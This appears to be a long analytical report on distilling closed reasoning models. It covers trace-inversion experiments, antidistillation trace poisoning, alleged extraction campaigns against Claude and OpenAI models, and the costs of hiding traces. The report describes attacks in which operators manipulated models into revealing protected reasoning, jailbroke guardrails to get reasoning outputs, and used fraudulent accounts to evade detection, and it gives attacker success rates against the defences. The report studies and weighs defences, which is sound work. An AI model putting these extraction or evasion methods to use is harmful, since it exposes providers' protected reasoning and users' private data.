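Users of GPT-5.4 mini see only answers and summaries, so the second experiment tests a more realistic attack. The results have no row for real traces because nobody outside OpenAI has them. The team ran the experiment once with the weak helper and once with R1 as the helper.

| Training text | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
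|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% | 28.9% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Its answers with summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Weak helper's traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% | 22.9% | 9.1% |
| Inverted traces, weak helper | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% | 25.6% | 10.2% |
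| R1's traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% | 33.2% | 9.8% |
| Inverted traces, R1 as helper | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 10.0% |

In the paper, Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before any fine-tuning. Training on inverted traces raised its score to 52.4%, while training on summaries and answers lowered it to 16.4%. Of the 36-point difference between the two fine-tuned students, about 10 points therefore come from the gain from inverted traces and about 26 from the damage done by summaries and answers.

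That damage looks more like a fault in the output than a loss of ability. Training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers took Qwen from 28.3% to 1.6% on JEEBench and to zero on LiveCodeBench, while the same student trained on R1's summaries and answers kept most of its ability. The students of GPT-5.4 mini probably stopped writing answers in a form the grading software could read. If so, the low scores show that the crudest way of copying a closed model failed in this set-up, but they are weak evidence of how much the summaries contain.

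The paper also stresses Qwen's result on JEEBench with the weak helper, where inverted traces gave 31.6% and the helper's own traces 19.7%. Qwen scored 28.3% before fine-tuning, so the inverted traces made it only slightly better, and most of the gap arose because the helper's own traces made it much worse. Llama's score on the same test hardly changed. On MATH500, Qwen gained 2 points, which is ten problems and well within chance, and Llama gained 6, about as much as it gained from the helper's own traces.

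The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement over the weak helper came from GPT-5.4 mini, because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the inverted traces and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the helper's. To isolate GPT-5.4 mini's contribution, the team would have to give the same inversion model the helper's answers, or published solutions, and compare the students trained on the resulting traces.

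With R1 as the helper, a rival had little reason to query GPT-5.4 mini at all. For Qwen, R1's own traces matched the inverted ones on JEEBench, did worse on MATH500 and did better on LiveCodeBench. They were clearly better for Llama in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding R1's traces to the inverted ones and changing how they presented coding answers. The best combination brought Llama to 57.6% on MATH500 and 21.6% on JEEBench, 2 points below R1's traces alone on both.

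This is because R1, a free model, performs at least as well as GPT-5.4 mini, the supposedly stronger target, so a rival could learn nothing from the target that it couldn't learn from R1. In the team's own tests, R1 scores 91.6% on MATH500, 87.1% on JEEBench and 74.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 91.4%, 85.1% and 66.9% for GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to be most useful when the closed model is well ahead of the best helper available. That situation worries frontier developers, but these experiments reproduce it only artificially, by restricting the rival to a helper with 1.5 billion parameters.

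Cost wouldn't prevent such an attack, since the 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28. With R1 as the helper, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's score from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. The 80.8% was this student's best MATH500 score in any of the experiments, but it may reflect the larger number of examples more than anything specific to GPT-5.4 mini. The paper has no matching run on 15,000 of R1's own traces.

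Coding hardly benefited from any of the methods. All the training sets, including R1's real traces, lowered Llama's LiveCodeBench score, and only R1's own text clearly raised Qwen's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical style of the traces and a mismatch with the output format that the benchmark expects. Giving Llama only the bare answers to coding questions raised its score on HumanEval+, a test of short Python functions, from 20.7% to 51.2%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell by almost half.

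The experiments with wrong and damaged traces suggested that a student model mostly needs examples of coherent reasoning, which is why inverted traces can work. An inversion model can supply such examples using any open reasoning model. Nobody has yet shown that it can recover specialised knowledge or a solution that appears only in the hidden trace, and by construction it has no access to either.

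### OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with visible text

OpenAI has the hidden traces of its own models, so it can run the experiment that outsiders can't. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much a student gains from those traces. The baseline was training on the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a user normally sees. OpenAI then tested how much more cyber capability a student acquires if it also has the teacher's exact traces. All the training runs began from the same pretrained student.

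OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* gives the fullest press account of the results. The teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity. After a first round of fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually performed better than the one trained on summaries, as IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* also reports. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation that OpenAI tested. With less, the student trained on summaries did better.

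According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the further training was reinforcement learning, and the computation was the inference budget, meaning how much computation a model may use while it works on an answer. This account is less precise than OKdiario's because it says the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets" but doesn't mention that the order reversed at lower ones. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, omits the condition altogether and reports that exact traces won after both kinds of training, which makes the result seem much stronger.

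None of these accounts gives a benchmark score, so the advantage at the largest budget could be one point or twenty. They also don't report the number of training examples or how much the results varied between runs. The most useful missing figure for judging whether secrecy works is how much the baseline student improved over the same model before training. If visible text alone produced most of the gain, hiding the traces protects only the rest.

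The length of the traces could explain the reversal. A student trained on full traces tends to write at length before it answers, so a small budget may cut it off. A student trained on summaries finishes sooner, and reinforcement learning can then teach it to reason in its own way. The press accounts neither confirm nor rule out this explanation, but if it is right, exact traces help a student mainly when its budget is large.

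For a rival that plans its own reinforcement learning, this is the most relevant experiment so far, because it compares the same student with and without exact traces after further training. The comparison favours exact traces only slightly. A rival limited to visible text would apparently do better than one with exact traces at small budgets and worse at the largest. The largest budget matters most in serious cyberattacks, where an attacker can let a model work on a single target for a long time, so OpenAI's concern isn't unreasonable. According to OKdiario, OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of capabilities for cyberattacks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also disclosed a result that partly undercuts it.

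The baseline was also fairly rich, because the tool interactions in an agent task record which files the model opened, which commands it ran and what came back. Much of the work is therefore visible even when the reasoning is hidden. A student model trained on mathematics that sees only a summary and a final answer has less to learn from, so exact traces might help it more. On the other hand, neither of the students that OKdiario describes learned from inverted traces, which a determined rival would probably try before settling for the summaries as they are.

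To benefit from exact traces, a rival must also be able to get them. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, attackers' average success rate at extracting an earlier trace fell from 54.0% on one of its models to 0.2% on another.

### Traces that teach badly

A provider might prefer to keep its traces visible and make them useless for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed the best-known way to do this. The method alters the probabilities from which the teacher draws each token. In simplified form, the teacher draws token v with probability

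q(v) ∝ p(v) · exp( λ Δ(v) )

where p(v) is its ordinary probability for the token and Δ(v) is an estimate of how much a student would suffer from training on it. The provider gets this estimate from a stand-in student of its own, by calculating which tokens would increase that student's errors on some later task. The setting λ controls the strength, and at zero the teacher writes normally.

Suppose the teacher would normally choose "divide" 60% of the time and "subtract" 30% of the time (these numbers are invented). If λΔ is 0 for "divide" and 1 for "subtract", the weight of "subtract" is multiplied by 2.72, which makes it about 1.4 times as likely as "divide". A token the teacher gave almost no probability would still be very unlikely. The trace should therefore remain plausible as the teacher's own text while containing many small choices that harm a model trained on it.

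Disturbing a teacher's text in any way makes it less useful for training students, so the fair comparison is with ordinary random sampling that lowers the teacher's accuracy by the same amount. On the two datasets in *Antidistillation Sampling*, students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse than those trained on ordinary samples at equal teacher accuracy. Raising λ harms the student more but also reduces the performance of the provider's own model.

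The method reduces the quality of the text as well as accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that it often produces ungrammatical text, meaningless tokens and repeating loops of tokens. The paper found different problems in traces from Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), another method from 2025, which fine-tunes the teacher itself to write text that is hard to learn from. Those traces changed topic abruptly or repeated the same point in other words.

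*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language in the middle of an English question. It calls the general pattern "anti-distillation hacking", in which the teacher still reaches the right final answer but its intermediate reasoning deteriorates. A test that checks only final answers would miss this. The deterioration harms the people for whom the provider kept the trace visible, because a customer who reads it to find where a calculation went wrong will find errors introduced by the defence.

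Later methods try to avoid this. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) lets the teacher write normally and rewrites the trace afterwards, so the defence can't affect the answers. It reports that this worked against students of up to 32 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* treats the problem as a contest in which the provider chooses the traces that leave the student weakest, assuming the student learns from them as well as it can. It aims to make the alterations harder to notice, and students trained on the altered traces again did worse than those trained on the originals.

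A rival that recognises a poisoned trace can throw it away, an objection Zhang and colleagues make to the whole approach. Trace inversion needs only correct answers and, preferably, summaries, so a rival can ignore the displayed reasoning and have an inversion model write replacement traces. Poisoned traces can therefore protect no more than hidden ones against a rival that knows about the alteration. They could protect more against a rival that doesn't know, since it would spend money training on text that weakens its student model. But it would probably find out fairly soon, because developers routinely test a model after fine-tuning it.

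A rival may not even need to discard the poisoned text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student on a teacher's traces, both without antidistillation sampling and with it at three strengths, then applied reinforcement learning. It concluded that this further training easily undoes the defence. That would be expected if the poison mostly teaches habits that lead to wrong answers, since reinforcement learning makes those habits less probable. However, the models were tiny. The student had 0.5 billion parameters and the teacher 1.5 billion, and the traces had a default limit of 1,024 tokens. Frontier models write much longer traces, which leave far more room for flaws that a reward for the final answer wouldn't correct.

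## Extraction from deployed models and the defences against it

The experiments show what a student model gains from a given kind of text, but not how much of that text rivals have collected. In 2026 several US developers published reports of attempts to copy their models. A developer can count the suspicious accounts and requests it detects, but it can't count the ones it misses or see what another company trains on the replies. The reports are therefore good evidence that rivals want the text, but much weaker evidence of how much capability they gained from it.

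### What three companies wanted from Claude

The first detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

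MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, and these concerned coding agents and tool use. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered similar topics, along with data analysis, computer vision and computer-use agents. In a later phase, Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about reasoning on many kinds of task, grading, and answering politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept.

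MiniMax alone produced about four fifths of the traffic. It wanted Claude's visible work with code and tools, and Anthropic does not list reasoning traces among MiniMax's targets. Hiding the traces would therefore have done little to protect most of what these companies collected.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write an account of the reasoning behind finished answers, much as Huang and colleagues had done with o1-mini. Such an account may differ from the hidden trace, though the experiments with inverted and damaged traces suggest that it could still train a student. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would also have supplied plenty of these accounts, at almost nine times the number of examples in Sky-T1's training set, although Anthropic doesn't say how many concerned reasoning.

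Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution.

The MiniMax case comes closest to showing that a company used the replies for training. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was working on. The campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would do this, but ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

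The amount of text in the 16 million exchanges is uncertain. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI. The research group Epoch AI puts R1's whole fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that even one company's third of the total would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". However, an equal third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The real shares were also far from equal. If all the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek obtained only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's set.

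Google has reported a smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. This campaign did target the chain of thought, and CNAS estimates its size at 1 to 2.5 billion tokens. Google didn't name the company responsible.

### A model can teach by grading

DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Anthropic says this made Claude function as a reward model, which scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

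Suppose DeepSeek's model makes four attempts to translate a program from one language to another, and Claude grades them 9, 4, 4 and 3 out of 10 (the numbers are invented). GRPO would turn these grades into advantages of +1.71, −0.43, −0.43 and −0.85, and training would make the first attempt more probable. DeepSeek's model acquires some of Claude's skill without ever reading Claude's reasoning or solutions, because Claude's judgement of good work determines which of the model's habits training reinforces.

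CNAS lists four ways to use a stronger model in training: generating new training data, cleaning existing data, extracting the chain of thought and grading. Only extracting the chain of thought requires access to the model's reasoning, so hiding the traces does not prevent the other three. A simple program can grade a sum, but CNAS points out that it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large converted program still does everything it did before. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model can learn from another's judgements about which answers are better and why.

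Grading matters most to a rival that runs its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's account of R1 suggests that good problems and a reliable checker are among the hardest parts of a training method to copy. A closed model can supply substitutes for both. According to Anthropic, companies that distil Claude may want tens of thousands of new reinforcement learning tasks as well as grades. The rival can use these in its own method, but it hasn't learned what problems or rewards Anthropic used.

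DeepSeek's exchanges were too few to grade a large training run directly. R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts per step, so 150,000 grades would cover fewer than 300 of its 10,400 steps. The same grades would support a longer run if DeepSeek used them to train its own grader.

### The September report on Moonshot and six others

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers all kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation in one chapter. The September figures below come from unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

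| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
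| SenseTime | – | no figure |

The five September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but the counts don't show how much.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot of forwarding questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude, rather than using ordinary bulk querying, and presenting Claude's replies as Kimi's own, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says Moonshot then trained its own models on the exchanges, and that DeepSeek relayed its customers' conversations in a similar way.

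Relaying gives a company realistic training data, because the questions come from its own users. It also gives those users better answers straight away. Moonshot would therefore have had a reason to relay requests even if it had never trained on the replies, so the number of relayed requests is not a count of training examples.

Anthropic's allegation about hidden traces matters more for the value of secrecy. In February Anthropic said only that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. By September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic said that Moonshot had turned encrypted reasoning from Claude back into full traces. If that is true, at least one rival has had the same material as the student models in the most favourable experiments, not just summaries or imitations.

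Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has reported. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. According to unwire.hk, Alibaba told Claude to write out its reasoning, and Anthropic links the results to three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations from data vendors, so SenseTime apparently had no need to query Claude. A provider can't stop such purchases by watching for suspicious requests from the company doing the training.

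The report describes collection in detail but gives less detail about the results. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* (2026) notes that the findings don't mean that Chinese models are copies of Claude, and that some experts doubt whether distillation alone can explain how fast those models have improved. In February Anthropic had claimed that the progress of these companies depended "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that claim, which would require comparing the same model with and without the extracted text. Anthropic also concluded that distillation strengthens the case for US export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported.

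### OpenAI's account of July 2026

On 30 September OpenAI published its own accusation against Moonshot, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It describes an effort to extract hidden reasoning traces, which OpenAI calls "protected reasoning". OpenAI says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing the reasoning where they could read it, without breaking its encryption or reaching stored conversations.

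The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. Its investigators then found related activity in a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI says it had fully disrupted by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

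That is about four requests per user over two days, so a check for heavy users alone would have missed nearly all of them. By contrast, at Alibaba's peak, the average account sent Claude more than 800 requests a day.

OpenAI described the requests as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. As Tom's Hardware points out, it also didn't say which models the operators had targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The operators would have obtained about 16,000 traces if every request had worked, nearly as many as NovaSky used for Sky-T1, but only 160 if one in a hundred had. The missing success rate is the most important figure because 16,000 traces could matter a great deal to a rival and 160 very little.

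The attribution is also weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the activity. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company cited no technical evidence for the link. When asked, OpenAI said it would share nothing more "for security reasons". That may be sound, since a full explanation would reveal to the operators how OpenAI had caught them, but it means outsiders cannot assess the claim.

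In July, before OpenAI's accusation, Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial and the accusation could both be true, because people linked to Moonshot could have tried to collect traces in July without Moonshot using any of the traces to train Kimi K3.

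### What the hidden traces contained

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) showed in August, in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The three companies then closed the weakness, which OpenAI has confirmed was real. The work is independent of the companies' accusations. It makes those accusations more plausible by showing that someone with ordinary customer access could have done what they describe, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot did so.

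Panfilov and colleagues had no originals to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. The two were close on most of 120 programming problems. They describe the recovered traces as more detailed than the providers' summaries, but this is a qualitative judgement and doesn't measure how much more a student model would learn from the traces. The traces included material missing from the visible reply, such as intermediate hypotheses and private data. Some contained hazardous information even though the model had refused the request in its reply.

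Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs that Chinese models learned from Claude. In one example, they gave Kimi K3 the first sentence of Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning about a physics problem and let it continue. Kimi's visible answer then opened with the same heading as Claude's and nearly the same explanation. The likeness is striking, but this is only one example, and the problem has a standard solution. Kimi could also have picked up the wording from Claude's visible answers, which circulate widely, so the example is weak evidence about whether Moonshot trained on hidden traces.

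### What the defence figures measure

In November OpenAI published test results for stronger protections. When attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request, their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, OpenAI reports. The success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% when attackers targeted the reasoning for the current request, according to Asianet Newsable.

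A campaign of 16,000 requests would yield about 8,600 traces at the first of these rates and 32 at the second. Thirty-two good traces could still improve a student model that only needs a pattern to follow, but a rival can get such traces from an open-weight model. Teaching a student something its base model lacks seems to take far more traces, so the reduction would be valuable.

Real attackers might do better. IT之家 reports that the attackers in OpenAI's test were six AI models that could not see the target's internal workings. They adapted to the system's responses, which makes the test harder to pass than one with a fixed list of attacks. But the test covers only the approaches those six models found, and a well-funded company can put people on the problem for months. Three providers had left open the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues reported, and learned of it only from outsiders.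 An average can also hide one approach that works much more often than the rest.

OpenAI's test covered only the hidden trace, so even a perfect result wouldn't show how well a rival could do with answers, summaries, grades or inverted traces. In OpenAI's study of student models, exact traces usually gave better results after the first fine-tuning, but after further training the student trained on visible text was behind only at the largest computing budget.

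Anthropic's figure covers a wider range of output. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic claims that "early evidence" shows new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Unlike OpenAI's figure, this one measures activity on a live service, so it reflects what real opponents did. But Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it recognises. If a rival learned to look more like ordinary customers, or bought transcripts as SenseTime allegedly did, the measured amount would fall while the rival kept collecting.

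A 90% cut would leave about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, and a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. Even 1.5 million is almost twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The reduction should hurt a company that depends on enormous volume, but not one that needs a few thousand well-chosen examples.

Some of the traffic doesn't pass through the developers' own systems. Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to Claude and other models, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the outputs with the developers. CNAS argues that if a company spreads its requests over several such services, each provider can see only a fragment of the campaign. OpenAI has said its next step is to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own service.

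Besides these technical measures, OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week over unauthorised distillation, and that the numbers rose sharply over the summer. As with the exchange counts, the rise could mean more attempts, better detection or both. OpenAI also shares signs of such activity with other developers.

### What the US government and CNAS add

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. ASIS International reports that he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (techniques that get round a model's restrictions). His description closely resembles Anthropic's February account and may be based on it. On 22 April, the House Foreign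 Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible.

In early September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu and dated the activity back to late 2024, according to unwire.hk. Three of those companies, including StepFun, do not appear in Anthropic's February report, and StepFun is also not among the seven companies in its September report. The agencies therefore seem to have had information beyond those two reports. It could have come from their own intelligence or from other developers, so it is hard to judge how independent the warning is.

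China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The second point is true of distillation in general but doesn't address the charge that these companies used fraudulent accounts.

CNAS makes the fullest case that the extracted data has been useful. It argues that competent Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they put so much effort into distillation without benefiting from it. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese developers to stop relying on "shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. It notes that China has fewer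 firms selling expert-written data and reinforcement learning environments, which suggests that developers there get such material elsewhere.

The companies probably gain something, but we can't tell how much from this evidence. A company may reasonably pay for a modest improvement, and relaying requests also immediately gives its customers better answers.

CNAS acknowledges this limit. Measuring the effect of distillation directly would mean training the same Chinese base model twice, with and without the extracted data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS expects the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. CNAS says that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern if science and programming skills are easier to extract,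 but so would a company's decision to concentrate its limited computing power on commercially useful skills. CNAS nevertheless considers the evidence sufficient for the government to act, a judgement about risk that doesn't depend on distillation explaining most of China's progress.

### What secrecy costs customers

When a company hides a closed model's reasoning traces from a few rivals, it also hides them from every customer. How much this harms a customer depends on the task. A programmer can run tests on the code a model returns, and a mathematician can check each line of a proof, so neither has much need for the trace. A customer who asks whether a contract carries a particular risk has fewer ways to check the answer. The full reasoning might show that the model misread a clause early, or considered an objection and dropped it for a bad reason, and a summary can leave out both.

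Even with a visible trace, the customer might miss the error. Traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens and may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. There is little evidence on how often people with access to full traces catch mistakes that others miss. The loss is real but hard to measure, and it mainly affects customers who rely on the model's judgement when they can't test the result.

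The clearest evidence of harm concerns privacy. Developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents, and these logs can include encrypted reasoning that the developers can't read. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks of this reasoning from public repositories and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including passwords. Some of the personal information wasn't in anything the user had typed, because the model had taken it from its memory of earlier conversations. Other users had tried to remove sensitive information from their logs before publishing them, but couldn't find it in the encrypted blocks.

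This leak depended on the weakness that the providers have since closed. But logs remain public, and their owners still can't inspect the encrypted parts. The owners have to trust that nobody will find another way to read those parts.

Closing the weakness can also inconvenience honest developers. Panfilov and colleagues explain that providers made encrypted reasoning portable partly so that customers could edit a conversation or switch between models without losing the model's earlier work. According to IT之家, OpenAI's newest models now discard later reasoning if a customer changes an earlier message. If an honest developer trims a long conversation, the model may therefore have to work things out again.

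There are, however, good reasons to hide some traces, especially in biology and cybersecurity. The hidden traces sometimes contained dangerous information that the model had correctly withheld from its reply, and publishing the traces would have revealed it. OpenAI also warns that a rival could use extracted reasoning to train a model without the original's safeguards. These reasons are less convincing for a contract or a tax calculation, where hiding the traces mainly protects the provider's lead over competitors.

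Detecting distillation also requires providers to watch their customers closely. According to Xataka, Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind. In March, without telling users, it introduced a mechanism that checked for signs such as Chinese time zones, proxies and domains linked to Chinese AI companies. Anthropic withdrew it after a researcher discovered it and critics objected. The company has also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because people most often exploited those routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

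## OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek says it taught R1 to reason by reinforcement learning. OpenAI has claimed since January 2025 that DeepSeek also trained on the output of OpenAI's models. The dispute matters because R1 is the best-known strong reasoning model whose developer has explained how it was built, and if OpenAI is right, that explanation is incomplete. OpenAI has since given more detail about how DeepSeek's staff accessed OpenAI's models, but it has not published evidence of what DeepSeek did with the output.

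### The first accusations, January to April 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Later that month, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, and said publicly that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of the evidence.

Bloomberg also reported that in autumn 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API. According to the Taipei Times, Microsoft and OpenAI then investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained the data without authorisation. The timing is consistent with the allegation, since DeepSeek was preparing V3 and R1 that autumn. But "a large amount" could mean a few thousand replies or many millions, and the link to DeepSeek was tentative.

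Others soon stated the claim more firmly than OpenAI had. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published a report on DeepSeek. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed the guardrails in its models to extract "reasoning outputs", and had used its models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. The committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Mahmood (2026) later quoted this passage to the same committee in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*.

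OpenAI's statement to the committee is more useful than anything it had told the press, because it distinguishes extracting reasoning from grading and filtering text. Extracted reasoning would give DeepSeek text to train on. Grading and filtering would improve DeepSeek's own text without adding any of OpenAI's, and would leave little evidence for an outsider to find in the finished model.

### The memo of February 2026

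OpenAI returned to the subject on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the select committee, *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US developers. *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026) quotes the memo's two main factual claims.

OpenAI first wrote that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" finding ways round its access restrictions. It said the accounts reached its models through third-party routers, which pass on requests and hide their source. OpenAI can see the requests, accounts and network addresses on its platform, but it has to infer who is behind them, and the published quotations don't explain how it linked the accounts to DeepSeek employees.

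OpenAI's second claim, which begins "We also know", is that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access US models and "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". A provider can tell from the pattern of requests that a program is sending them, but it can't normally see the program or learn from the requests alone what its users intend to do with the replies. OpenAI may have had another source, such as code that someone had published or passed on, but it names none in the quoted passages. It also refers to US models in general, so some of the activity may have involved other companies' models.

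Neither claim includes the allegation that DeepSeek trained a particular model on OpenAI's output. The charge of free-riding and the Reuters headline both depend on inferring it. The inference is reasonable, since a competing AI developer that collects replies in bulk and hides its identity probably wants training data. But DeepSeek had other reasons to do both. OpenAI doesn't offer its service in China, so an employee there would have had to hide where a request came from even to get help with ordinary programming.

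DeepSeek also had to query OpenAI's models automatically to test its own. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper compares R1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini on thousands of benchmark questions. It says that GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on two open-ended tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, as the tests' designers had specified. For the full o1, DeepSeek used OpenAI's published scores because the API was hard to reach from mainland China. Some automated access and grading would therefore have appeared in OpenAI's logs even if DeepSeek had never distilled anything. OpenAI told the committee in 2025 that DeepSeek had used the grading to prepare training data, which testing wouldn't explain, but it didn't publish the requests that would show this.

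The memo seems to contain few numbers. Press reports on it give no dates, no number of accounts or requests, and no list of the models that DeepSeek's staff queried. When Anthropic made its own accusation eleven days later, it gave a figure for DeepSeek's use of Claude. Without a similar figure from OpenAI, outsiders cannot judge whether DeepSeek collected enough text to matter.

OpenAI also described a wider problem that included networks of unauthorised resellers and occasional activity from Russia. Mahmood quotes OpenAI's claim that it had seen signs of distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories.

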